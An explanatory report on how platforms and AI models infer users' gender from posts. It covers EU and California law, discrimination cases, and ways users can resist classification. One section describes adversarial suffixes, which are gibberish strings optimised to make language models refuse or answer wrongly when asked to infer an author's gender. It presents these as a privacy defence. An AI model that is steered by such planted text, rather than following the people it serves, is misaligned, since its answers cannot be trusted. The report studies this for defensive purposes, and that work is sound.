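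ConductAtlas' *Sensitive Personal Information Disclosure and Processing* reproduces the relevant clause from the May 2026 version of TikTok's policy. In it, TikTok states that the information users provide may include sensitive personal information, and lists what state privacy laws count as sensitive, including "status as transgender or nonbinary". The clause adds that users may choose whether to include such information in what they post. The January version, quoted by the security company Malwarebytes (2026), referred to what users "disclose in survey responses or in your user content". If a user says in a video that she is transgender, she has given TikTok that information, and the clause covers it.

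TikTok states in a separate clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cross-Device Tracking and Demographic Inference*, that it infers information "such as your age, gender, and interests". The clause does not list transgender status, though "such as" means that the list is not complete. Inferred interests could also come close to indicating that status, if TikTok recorded that someone often watches videos about transitioning.

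TikTok does not appear to have been asking for new data in the clause about sensitive information. It said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that it had used this type of language since 2024 and that state laws required it to describe such information. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *TikTok users panic over the app’s ‘immigration data’ collection*, traced the clause's wording on immigration status to California law, and an expert he interviewed had found that wording in the August 2024 policy. Duong and Naidu (2026), in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, listed what had changed in January, including the collection of data from users' interactions with AI, but did not list gender identity.

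TransVitae's broader argument doesn't depend on this clause being new, because any company that stores a label may have to hand it over, whoever owns the company at the time. The article argues that this is a risk but cites no case in which TikTok gave a government someone's inferred gender.

A government can also link posts to an identity by asking people for their accounts. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that US Customs and Border Protection proposed in December 2025 to require certain visitors to submit five years of their social media history. Under such a rule, a transgender traveller would have to connect her posts to her passport. An official could then infer her gender from the posts and compare it with the one in the passport, even if no platform had ever labelled her gender.

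## What do consent and the law require?

Casey published the post about the baby and the sleeping husband, so anyone may read it, but left the gender field blank. Letting people read the post does not obviously give a company permission to infer Casey's gender and keep a record of it.

### Does publishing a post permit the guess?

One argument for allowing gender inference without consent is that people who see Casey's post already form some impression of who wrote it, and nobody thinks they need permission. Software that does the same uses only words that Casey chose to make public. A rule requiring consent would also stop useful research. Someone studying attitudes to vaccination in millions of posts can't ask every author, and the authors who agreed might differ from those who didn't.

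This argument is strongest for researchers who only want totals, because they can count the labels and then delete them, leaving Casey little affected. But a platform attaches the label to Casey's account and keeps using it. The comparison with a human reader also fails for a platform as large as Tumblr, since no reader remembers a guess about each of its 81.8 million users.

People also can't easily consent to revealing something when they don't know they are revealing it. Casey can see that the post mentions a husband, but nobody who leaves "http://" off a web address, one of the clues in the 2011 Twitter study, is choosing to disclose their gender.

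The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy in Context* (2010) that information is not simply private or public. Each setting has norms about who may pass what information to whom, and on what terms. Breaking those norms violates privacy even if the information was already available. For example, a patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to an employer. Nissenbaum calls this contextual integrity, and it depends on five things:

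| | Casey's post | Casey's inferred gender |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | Casey | Casey |
| Who passes it on | Casey | The platform |
| Who receives it | Followers and other readers | The advertising system |
| Kind of information | A complaint about a bad night | A gender label |
| Terms | Casey posts by choice and can delete it | The platform creates it without asking |

Nissenbaum treats common practice as only a starting point, and holds that a new practice must also serve the purposes and values of its setting. On her account, a platform can't defend profiling just by saying that it is now common enough on social media to be the norm. But people disagree about the purposes and values of social media, because users come to talk to each other while advertising pays for the service. The theory is better at explaining why "it was public anyway" is a poor defence than at settling which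 uses are acceptable.

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, start from the conclusion a company draws and not from the post. They argue that data protection law gives people some control over the data that go into a system but little over what comes out. Under their proposal, a company would have to justify a high-risk inference before drawing it, by showing:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
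- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose
- that the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

For inferred gender, the second test would separate uses that consent forms tend to group together. Gender is relevant to an ad for maternity clothes but not to a job ad. The third test would expose uneven errors. A system that is 90% accurate overall is hard to call reliable if it mislabels 40% of people whose gender expression isn't cisgender, as X did in the 2023 survey.

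The proposal is not law, and it might not cover most gender labels. Wachter and Mittelstadt use "high-risk" to mean inferences that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify and are used in important decisions. A platform would say that a gender label used to choose a shoe advert is not high-risk, but Casey, who is hiding from a former partner, would disagree.

### Is an inferred gender personal data?

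The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies only to personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If an inferred gender falls outside that definition, Casey has no GDPR rights over it.

A gender label arguably counts as personal data because "any information" covers opinions as well as facts. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were personal data about the candidate. The Court said information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A gender label relates to Casey in all three ways, because it describes Casey, the platform made it to choose what Casey sees, and it changes what Casey sees.

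Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues consider it unsettled whether an inference is personal data. In *YS and Others* (2014), the Court held that an official's legal analysis of an application for a residence permit was not itself personal data, although the facts in it were. A company could argue by analogy that an inference is its own analysis. The analogy seems weak to me, since the official was applying the law to known facts, while a gender label is a new factual claim about the person. *Nowak* is a later case and more similar to gender inference.

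The person must also be identifiable. A platform that holds Casey's email address and a record of Casey's devices can hardly deny that Casey is. A researcher who holds the posts without the account name has a better argument. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that data with the names replaced by codes are not always personal data for every holder. It depends on whether the holder has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. Lermen and colleagues' tests on pseudonymous users showed that those means are getting cheaper.

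The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so it may not cover Casey's former partner when he asks a chatbot who wrote her posts. If he stalks or threatens her, other laws apply, but they don't stop the chatbot from guessing.

### When a gender label reveals something more sensitive

The GDPR gives special category data stronger protection than other personal data. This category includes data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and sexual orientation, but not gender. A company needs explicit consent or another specific exception to process such data, and legitimate interests are not enough.

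A gender label can allow someone to deduce something on the list. The leading ruling on such deductions is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). Lithuania required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission put most of each declaration online. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but a reader who sees a man's name in a man's declaration can deduce his sexual orientation.

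The Court held that this kind of deduction counts, so publishing data liable to disclose someone's sexual orientation indirectly is processing of special category data. The GDPR restricts data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" sexual orientation, and "concerning" could suggest a more direct link. The Court rejected that distinction, partly because the GDPR's own definition of data concerning health uses the word "reveal". It also reasoned that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the stronger protection.

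Casey's post mentions a husband, which by itself reveals nothing about sexual orientation. If a platform adds the label "male", the post and the label together suggest that Casey is gay or bisexual.

The suggestion that a user is a gay or bisexual man will often be false. Suppose 1,000 users mention "my husband", and 950 of them are women and 50 are men. A classifier that ignores the word "husband" labels 80% of each gender correctly, so it labels 190 of the women and 40 of the men as male. Anyone who combined the male label with the mention of a husband would list 230 users as gay or bisexual men, but 83% of them would be women.

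A platform can't avoid the stronger protection by showing that the list is inaccurate. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which arose from a decision by Germany's competition authority, the Court held that this protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to find it out.

The scope of the 2022 ruling is disputed. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, a commentary on a law firm's blog, calls it a very broad interpretation that is likely to affect organisations significantly. On the widest reading, almost any detailed account history would be special category data, because someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation or illness from it. On a narrower reading, the ruling concerns named partners on a public website, where the deduction is nearly certain. A platform that stores "female" and never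 combines it with other data can reasonably argue that the label is ordinary data, but a platform that lets advertisers select men interested in gay dating can't reasonably say the same of the data it uses to select them.

Transgender status is harder to classify because the GDPR does not name it. A lawyer would have to argue that it falls under sex life or under health, for instance because a record reveals medical treatment. If a regulator accepted that argument, a stored change of label from "male" to "female" could count as special category data because it could reveal that the person is transgender.

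Companies may process special category data that a person has "manifestly made public", an exception relevant to the argument about public posts. The Court read it narrowly in *Schrems v Meta* (2024). Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not allow Meta to collect other data about his orientation from outside its platform and use them to personalise his ads.

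### A train company and its customers' titles

SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, required every customer to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021. France's Council of State then asked the Court of Justice of the EU for guidance. The Court's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) summarises the answer, given in *Mousse* (C-394/23).

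SNCF presumed these customers' gender identity from the titles they declared, not from a software analysis of their writing. The ruling is still relevant to inferred gender because SNCF wanted the information for a similar reason, to personalise its commercial messages.

One of the company's two justifications was that it needed the title to carry out its contract with the customer. The Court found that addressing people as "Monsieur" or "Madame" was not indispensable to a rail journey, since the company could use a neutral greeting. SNCF also pointed to night trains with compartments reserved for one gender. That might justify asking the passengers who book them, but not asking every customer.

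The other justification was legitimate interests. The Court held that this fails if any one of three things is true:

- the company did not tell customers which legitimate interest it was pursuing when it collected the data
- it processed more than was strictly necessary for that interest
- the customers' rights could outweigh the interest, in particular because of a risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity.

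The operative text, reproduced in the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment*, adds that the customers' right to object does not affect whether the processing is necessary, so a company can't make unnecessary processing lawful by letting customers object to it.

### Does X have a valid legal basis?

X says its basis for inferring gender is legitimate interests. To show that it informs users, it can cite its data-processing statement, which names gender among its inferences and explains that advertising revenue supports the service. But *Mousse* requires companies to inform people at the time of collection, and a table behind the privacy policy is easy to miss. Most respondents in the 2020 pilot did not know whether they had given Twitter their gender.

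Necessity is a bigger problem. The test is whether X could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively in a way that intrudes less on people's rights. X could ask users their gender, or choose ads by the subject of the posts on the screen. X might answer that neither works as well, because many people won't say and a post about football doesn't reveal who would buy a dress. SNCF could not argue this, because it would lose nothing by using a neutral greeting. But X would need evidence for its claim, and the Tumblr engineers, for example, reported none for targeting by gender.

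X would also have to explain why it needs so much data. Its inputs include the accounts users exchange direct messages with, which goes well beyond what they chose to publish.

The balance of interests tends to favour users too. The errors most affect people who don't identify simply as a man or a woman, which is close to the risk of discrimination that the Court singled out. In the 2023 case on Meta, the Court held that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent. X could reply that the dispute was mainly about data Meta had gathered outside Facebook, and X does ask for consent before using partners' data to personalise ads.

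X also asks for consent before it shares inferences with business partners or personalises the service based on someone's inferred identity. Asking is therefore practical, and X could ask about inferred gender too.

I think X's position is weak for advertising and less clear for ranking posts, where the Court has given less guidance. None of these rulings concerned gender inferred from behaviour. A court or Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises X in the EU, would have to apply them to the details of X's system.

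### Seeing, removing and correcting the label

If an inferred gender is personal data, users have a right to a copy of it. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out that people can use this right only if they know the system exists. The right also doesn't cover other people's data. If X labelled Casey female partly because of Casey's friends, it can't hand over the friends' records, so Casey can't fully check how X chose the label.

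Users can also object to how a company uses their data. If the company uses it for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, it must stop. For other uses based on legitimate interests, such as ranking posts, users must give reasons specific to their situation, and the company may refuse if it has compelling reasons to continue. A transgender woman might therefore have to tell a platform that she is transgender to stop it from guessing her gender.

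The right to correct personal data creates the same difficulty. The Court of Justice of the EU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) describes the leading case, *Deldits*, C-247/23. VP, an Iranian transgender man, received refugee status in Hungary in 2014 after submitting medical certificates about his gender identity, but the asylum authority registered him as female. In 2022 he asked it to correct the entry, and it refused because he had not proved he had undergone surgery.

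The Court held that authorities must correct inaccurate data about gender identity in a public register. They may ask for evidence reasonably needed to show that the entry is wrong, and a medical certificate can be enough. They may never demand proof of surgery, because that violates the rights to physical integrity and private life. Hungary couldn't use its lack of a legal procedure for recognising a change of gender as an excuse.

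An official recorded VP's gender; no program inferred it from his writing. The ruling is still relevant to inferred gender because it says that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. If the register existed to identify VP, the entry should have shown the gender he lived as.

A platform could try to use the same principle in its own defence, arguing that "male, 71% probability" is an accurate record of an estimate even when the person is a woman, or that the label only predicts which ads she will respond to. X would find this hard to argue because its settings page has a heading for gender and describes the inferred entry as "the one associated with your account based on your profile and activity". Most readers would take this as a statement about their gender.

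Users can correct their gender label on X in a few clicks, without a medical certificate. But as Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues observe, correcting it requires people to disclose more about their gender, so X ends up with the answer that Casey had withheld. A person who wants no label would do better to object or ask X to delete it. In describing its inferences, X promises that users can "review and modify" them but does not mention removing them.

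### Limits on advertising and on AI

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses special category data. The ban applies even if the user consents, so it is stricter than the GDPR. Advertisers can still target women, because gender is not a special category. But the ban uses the GDPR's definition of special category data, so the dispute over C-184/20 also affects what it covers. An ad aimed at people labelled male who mention a husband would probably break the ban.

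Platforms must also let users see, from the ad itself, the main reasons they received it, so a user who got an ad because of an inferred gender should be able to find that out. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues argue that a similar duty for recommendation systems requires platforms to disclose how gender inference works. The largest platforms, including X, must also offer at least one way of ranking posts without profiling.

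The EU's AI Act regulates biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into categories using data about their bodies or behaviour. It bans systems that use biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few other traits, but not gender. Sorting people by other protected characteristics is not banned but can count as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and documentation.

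These rules probably don't apply to gender inferred from the words of a post. The Act defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices treat a system that infers emotions from how a person types as biometric, but not one that infers them from the text. Someone could argue that writing style is a behavioural characteristic, much like a way of walking, but that would go against the guidelines' approach.

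The legal analysis changes if a system also examines profile pictures, because facial images are the Act's standard example of biometric data. Platforms usually combine signals, so an analysis of text-based inference alone may not apply to the systems they run.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Two of the amendments would have weakened the protection of inferred gender.

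The first concerned what counts as personal data. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that data would not necessarily have been personal just because someone could use them to identify a person. A data broker that held the label "female" next to a code might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it, because only another company could connect the code to Casey.

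The second idea appeared in a leaked draft, but the Commission removed it before publishing its proposal. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports that it would have limited special category data to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. That would have undone much of C-184/20, and the combination of "male" and "husband" would have lost its protection. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reported that Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved" by the removal.

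*Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. White reports that the member states kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that they would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, with a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text. Germany had wanted its effects assessed first.

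The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position. Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. The campaign group noyb, which Schrems chairs, counted more than 1,000 amendments by members of Parliament to the privacy parts of the package. In its *Ranking*, noyb accuses member states of having largely accepted "massive loopholes". It published this nine days before the Council announced its position. That position left the definition unchanged, so the accusation fits the rules on AI training better than those on inferred gender.

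The AI part of the package moved faster. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. The GDPR rules on inferences remain in force for now.

### Inferences under California law

The text of the California Consumer Privacy Act settles one of the questions that are still open in the EU. The Act, which covers larger businesses and those that trade heavily in data, lists inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer's preferences or characteristics. A gender label in an advertising profile fits that description.

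In March 2022, the state's attorney general issued an opinion that people can demand to see such inferences, even if the business generated them itself and never bought or sold them. This applies only if the inference comes from the kinds of information that the statute lists and the business uses the inference to build a profile. A shop that works out a full postal code to deliver a parcel, and then discards the code, has not built a profile. Businesses may keep their algorithms secret, but they must disclose the inferences. The opinion does not bind courts, though they usually give such opinions weight.

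The attorney general's opinion also covered inferences drawn from public information, which the statute otherwise exempts. At the time, that exemption was for government records. Since 2023, it has also covered information that consumers make public themselves, which could include Casey's posts. The opinion's reasoning seems to extend to inferences from those posts, since an inference is new information that Casey did not publish, but the opinion was not written about social media posts.

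Californians can ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information about them, and to stop selling their personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising. The right to deletion is narrower, because it covers only information the business collected from the consumer. A platform could argue that it need not delete Casey's inferred gender because it did not collect that information from Casey.

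Data brokers face a stricter rule under California's Delete Act. Residents can send a single deletion request to all registered brokers, which had to start processing these requests in August 2026. Brokers must also delete inferences, including the gender labels they sell, but the law generally does not cover labels that a platform assigns to its own users.

California's privacy regulator also considered letting people opt out of profiling for behavioural advertising, but dropped the idea in 2025. The final rules took effect in January 2026 and concentrate on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Businesses have until 2027 to comply with that part. The rules do not cover a gender label used only to select ads.

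Like the EU, California treats sexual orientation as sensitive data, but not gender. Some other states, including Oregon and Delaware, expressly protect status as transgender or non-binary.

### When targeting becomes discrimination

Privacy law governs whether a company may hold a gender label, while equality law covers how people are treated because of their gender. The main equality cases on advertising involve gender that users had declared.

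In *Liapes v. Facebook*, Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman looking for life insurance, complained that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and gender. She alleged that advertisers used Facebook's tools to exclude women and older people, and that Facebook's own system for choosing who sees an ad did the same. Facebook required users to state their gender when they signed up.

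A trial court dismissed the case, but a California appeals court revived it in September 2023. It held that her claims, if true, could amount to discrimination under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a state law that guarantees equal access to the services of businesses. The court also rejected Facebook's defence under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for content supplied by others. Facebook had designed the targeting tools and used them to decide who saw the ads. At that stage the court had to assume the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Facebook had discriminated.

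The same reasoning could apply to an inferred gender, even a wrong one. The Unruh Act also protects people from discrimination based on a characteristic that a business believes they have. If a platform labelled a man female and withheld insurance ads from him for that reason, the classifier's mistake would not be a defence.

Two European decisions went further and found discrimination where the advertiser had not chosen a gender. The campaign group Global Witness had bought job ads on Facebook and let the platform choose who saw them. Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated on grounds of sex. In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, a public ombudsman, concluded that Facebook's system for distributing job ads discriminated indirectly.

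Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. The investigators therefore did not have to prove that Facebook used a gender label to choose viewers. A system that learned only from clicks could produce the same result. Neither decision is binding in the way a court judgment is, but both bodies can recommend changes, and people can cite their findings in court.

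EU equality law is strongest on employment. The directive on equal treatment in access to goods and services excludes "the content of media and advertising". That exclusion might cover only what an ad contains, or it might also cover the choice of who sees it. A woman who wasn't shown an ad for a loan would therefore have a less certain claim than one who wasn't shown an ad for a job.

Global Witness could count the men and women who saw its ads because Facebook reported the figures, using the gender in people's profiles. On a platform that doesn't collect users' gender, an investigator would have to survey the viewers or infer their gender. A ban on all gender inference would therefore protect people's privacy but make some discrimination harder to detect.

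## Can people avoid being classified?

People who don't want a gender label can try to correct the gender a platform has recorded for them, or make their posts harder to classify. Both help a little, but neither stops someone else from inferring their gender from their old posts.

### Changing the label on X

X lists the gender it has inferred for a user under their account information. On a computer in 2025, users could find this under "More", "Settings and privacy", "Your account" and "Account information", according to Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues. X's current help page says that people who only use the mobile app can instead request an archive of their data, which includes the demographic information X has inferred, and open it in a browser on a computer.

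Users can correct the gender label X assigns them, but X does not offer to remove it. Unless they use a legal right to object, users who want no label must state their real gender, enter a false one or leave X's guess in place.

Correcting the gender label on X also changes only that label. X keeps a separate list of inferred interests, so a woman who changes "male" to "female" may keep seeing ads chosen for those interests. If she once let X share its inferences with business partners, those partners may still have the old label.

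X's privacy settings have similar gaps. They control how X uses and shares data, but X does not describe them as a way to stop it inferring gender. X's *Personalization and data settings* describes a master switch that turns off every personalisation and data-sharing option on the page, and *Controlling your X privacy settings*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, advises people to turn them all off. The confusingly named option "Personalize based on your inferred identity" controls how X matches devices and contact details to an account, and does not refer to gender identity.

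X can also infer a gender for a device when nobody is logged in. Settings a user chooses while logged in apply to their account on every device, but not when they read X logged out. They have to change the settings again in each browser they use logged out.

The last option is to leave the platform. X permanently deactivates an account 30 days after its owner asks, unless the owner logs back in before then. X says the account's information is then "no longer available in our Production Tools", which is not a promise to delete every copy.

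### Replacing gendered words

The May 2026 version of X's privacy policy, recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), lists age range, languages and interests as examples of what X infers from "what you post and how you interact with X". If X also uses posts to infer gender, a user could try changing what they post.

Reddy and Knight (2016), in *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, built an early program that disguises an author's gender by replacing words. The user chooses the gender they want a classifier to predict. The program then checks how strongly each word is associated with that gender. If a word is associated with the other gender, the program looks for replacements that have a similar meaning and grammatical role but are associated with the chosen gender. It picks the one that best fits the two words on either side.

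A classifier labelled the author of "I'm so excited about tomorrow" female. When a program changed the sentence to "I'm so pumped about tommorrow", the classifier labelled the author male. The program added the spelling mistake because men in its data made that mistake more often.

The same trick works on Casey's post. The invented weights were +0.8 for "husband", +0.5 for "ugh" and −0.4 for "third", which gave a 71% chance that Casey is a woman. Suppose Casey writes this instead:

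> third night up with the baby and my partner slept through ALL of it

If "partner" has a weight of zero, only "third" still affects the sum. The sum falls from +0.9 to −0.4 and the probability to 40%, so the classifier labels Casey male. Casey's friends can still follow the story, but it no longer includes the groan.

Reddy and Knight tested their program on tweets and used users' first names to assign the reference gender labels. The table shows the results when every user tried to pass as the other gender.

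| Share of words changed | Classifier still matches the reference label |
|---|---|
| None | 69.7% |
| 2.6% | 62.1% |
| 5.9% | 48.4% |
| 15.2% | 22.2% |

The third row gives the best protection because the classifier, at 48.4% accuracy, does no better than chance. An accuracy of 22.2% gives less protection, since anyone who knew that users were disguising themselves could reverse the classifier's answers and be right 78% of the time.

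The program can also strengthen the signs of a user's own gender. When users asked for this, changing 4.5% of the words raised the classifier's accuracy from 69.7% to 80.3%. People whom classifiers often mislabel might prefer this to disguising their gender.

These results come from a fairly easy test. The classifier only counted single words, and the program was built to fool that kind of classifier and trained on similar tweets. Reddy and Knight also judged the quality of the new sentences on their own, without asking other readers. Some changes were harmless, such as "friend" to "buddy", but the program also turned "burgers" into "paninis". In one restaurant review it changed "my wife" to "my husband", so a person who posted the new version to hide their gender would be lying about their marriage.

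### Rewriting with an LLM

An LLM can rewrite whole sentences, so it can remove clues that have no obvious substitute. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, used two models. The first guesses the author's traits and explains which parts of the text revealed them. The second rewrites those parts, and the first then guesses again from the new version. In one example, the first rewrite removed direct references to the author's sex, so the guessing model relied on subtler uses of language. After a second rewrite, it could no longer infer the author's sex with any certainty.

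The researchers tested this on 426 Reddit users from their earlier study, each with no more than about 700 words of comments. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the users' traits correctly from the original comments. A commercial Microsoft tool that replaces names, places, dates and similar details with asterisks reduced its accuracy to 66.3%. Five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 reduced it to 41.6%. These figures combine eight traits, including location and occupation, so they don't show how well the method hides gender. Even if rewriting removed every clue to gender, a guess would still be right about half the time.

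Fifty people rated samples of both kinds of text, and the researchers converted the ratings to scales from 0 to 1. The samples were artificial posts modelled on real ones.

| | Microsoft's tool | LLM, one round | LLM, two rounds | LLM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Keeps the original meaning | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Usable in an online conversation | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

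The text stays readable, but each round removes more of what the author meant. In one sample, a 45-year-old teases a younger person about the Spice Girls and compares herself as a teenager to Madonna. After two rounds, the Spice Girls become "your popular bands" and Madonna becomes a "pop icon", and most of the joke is lost. In another sample, a South African's "yebo" (Zulu for "yes") becomes "indeed".

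Sometimes a text's topic is enough to suggest the author's gender. One person had written about which shade of lipstick they liked to wear. The rewriting removed every mention of the author being female, but GPT-4 still guessed female from the topic. Staab and colleagues are unsure whether to count such a text as anonymous, since the model was relying on a stereotype. The guess was right, so the answer makes little difference to the author.

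Cost is a smaller obstacle. The researchers put the price of one round with their most expensive model at under $0.035 per comment, and of all five rounds with a small open-weight model at about $0.002. For five rounds on 5,000 old comments, someone would pay up to $875 with the expensive model or about $10 with the small one. A small model can also run on the user's own computer, so the user doesn't have to show the original posts to a company. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) describes work on transferring the ability to anonymise text to lightweight models.

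### Making a model refuse to guess

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (February 2026) proposes a defence that combines a rewriting method with a piece of text that makes a model refuse to answer.

The rewriting builds on Staab and colleagues' method. It adds a list of the words a model attends to most when it guesses, and a step-by-step account of the reasoning behind the guess. A second model then rewrites the text to disrupt that reasoning. Its instructions allow it to change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I", but not to "my wife and I", which avoids false claims like the marriage in the restaurant review. The rewriting can still remove a lot of detail. In one example, "a bloke in Montreal" who loved the Bond films became "a person in a city" who loved "timeless movies", and the guess changed from male to female.

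The other part of the defence is a suffix, a string of text added to the end of a post. A program starts with a draft suffix, swaps a few pieces at random and keeps any change that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize". It repeats this up to 10,000 times. The finished suffix looks like a mixture of computer code and broken words.

The paper gives separate results for gender with one model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2:

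| Text the model saw | Correct gender guesses |
|---|---|
| Original | 79.25% |
| Rewritten | 52.83% |
| Original with suffix | 0% |

For gender, the suffix's large advantage over rewriting is mostly an effect of the scoring. The model scored 0% because it refused to answer, but whoever asked can still guess and be right about half the time. Rewriting had already brought the model's accuracy close to that level. The main benefit of a refusal is that a company labelling millions of accounts gets no answer to store. The test was probably small, since the first two percentages match 42 and 28 correct guesses out of 53.

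The researchers tested suffixes only on small open-weight models: versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Building a suffix requires a model's next-word probabilities, so they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro only on rewritten text. On real Reddit comments, rewriting reduced GPT-4o's accuracy across all traits from 78.6% to 30.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 72.9% to 32.9%. Staab and colleagues' method reduced them to 41.4% and 42.9%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a user can't know which model a stranger will use.

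An attacker who expects a suffix can remove it. Llama 3.1 guessed 57.1% of all traits correctly from undefended text and none from text with a suffix. When GPT-4o first removed anything strange from the text with a suffix, Llama 3.1 guessed 33.9% correctly.

Qwen2.5 tended to answer even after starting to refuse, so the researchers built a different suffix that pushes a model towards the wrong answer. In their example, the canoe club treasurer's comment mentions "buddies" and "city boys". Despite these clues, the model's response described the tone as less traditionally masculine and answered "Female". The reference label was male, so the defence worked, but few people would make the same mistake after reading "city boys".

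Suffixes in general look odd to human readers. The paper reports that posts with a suffix kept about 98% of their meaning, but software measured this by comparing the texts. A person would see a normal complaint about a baby followed by two lines of gibberish.

### What a disguise leaves exposed

Someone who rewrites every new post to hide their gender may still have years of older posts online. Deleting those posts doesn't remove copies that other people have saved. Deleting only the most revealing posts may not be enough either, as Khan and colleagues' deletion test showed.

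Rewriting posts also doesn't change signals outside the text, such as a user's name and contacts, so neutral prose does almost nothing to keep a classifier from inferring the gender of a user whose account is named Emily.

Casey chooses the wording of a post once, but anyone who saves a copy can try to infer Casey's gender from it again with each new model. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that text that protects against today's models may not protect against a more capable one. Their own test hints at this, where after five rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 rated its work about four percentage points more protective than other strong models did, because it had concentrated on the clues it would have used itself.

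Disguising a writing style can itself reveal the author's gender. If most people who used a rewriting tool were women avoiding harassment, a stranger could learn to treat the tool's bland style as a sign that the author is a woman. The risk would be smaller if many other people used the tool too.

Avoiding classification takes more work than classifying someone. A woman hiding from a former partner would have to run every post through a rewriting tool, check that the result was still true and accept that it sounded less like her, while he would only have to paste her posts into a chatbot.

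### What platforms could do instead

A platform can protect everyone at once by making fewer guesses or keeping them for less time. The main options have different costs:

| Option | Cost to advertisers | Cost to safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| Ask users, and accept no answer | People who don't answer drop out of gender-targeted audiences | Can't compare a stated gender with the writing |
| Choose ads by the subject of the page | Can't reach women or men on unrelated pages | None |
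| Estimate only group totals | Can't target anyone by gender | Can check for bias but can't flag an account |
| Refuse to guess when unsure | Smaller audiences | Miss more impostors |
| Delete labels after use | Must pay for a new guess each time | Can't recheck old decisions |

A platform's simplest option is to ask people their gender. Google lets account holders state a gender, add a custom one or decline, and uses neutral wording such as "Send them a message" for people who decline. It may use a stated gender to choose ads, but says it doesn't use pronouns for ads or other personalisation. If a platform made the same promise about gender, more people might be willing to answer.

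People who skip an optional gender question can still be classified if the company infers their gender. Tradable Bits, which sells software for collecting marketing data on fans, advises its clients to make the gender field optional because some fans may not want to answer. If a fan leaves it blank, the software infers a gender from their first name whenever more than 75% of people with that name in its database share one. Clients can't turn this off. In the company's own example, 80% of people named Mark are male, so the software labels every Mark male and is wrong about one in five of them.

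Advertisers don't need a gender label to choose ads by subject. A shop can advertise baby monitors beside Casey's post regardless of who wrote it or who is reading it. The shop would miss the same parents when they read about football, and a subject that attracts mostly men will still produce a mostly male audience. Such an audience is harmless for baby monitor ads, but it could mean that fewer women see job ads. For cheap banner ads, advertisers may lose nothing by giving up gender targeting, since at the prices in Neumann and colleagues' study, targeting men cost more per man reached than showing the ad to everyone.

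Researchers and auditors who need only totals can often survey a sample of users instead of inferring anyone's gender. If a platform asks 1,000 randomly chosen users their gender and all of them answer, the share of women in the sample will usually be within about three percentage points of the share among all users. People who refuse to answer could skew the result, but inferred labels have errors too, and a survey doesn't label the accounts of users who weren't asked.

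Advertisers lose more when a classifier leaves uncertain cases unlabelled. On the invented forum of 700 men and 300 women, labelling only the confident cases removed most of the wrong labels, but it also made an advertiser miss 40% of the women it could have reached. A safety team could miss an impostor, so it would have to weigh that risk against the false alarms it avoided.

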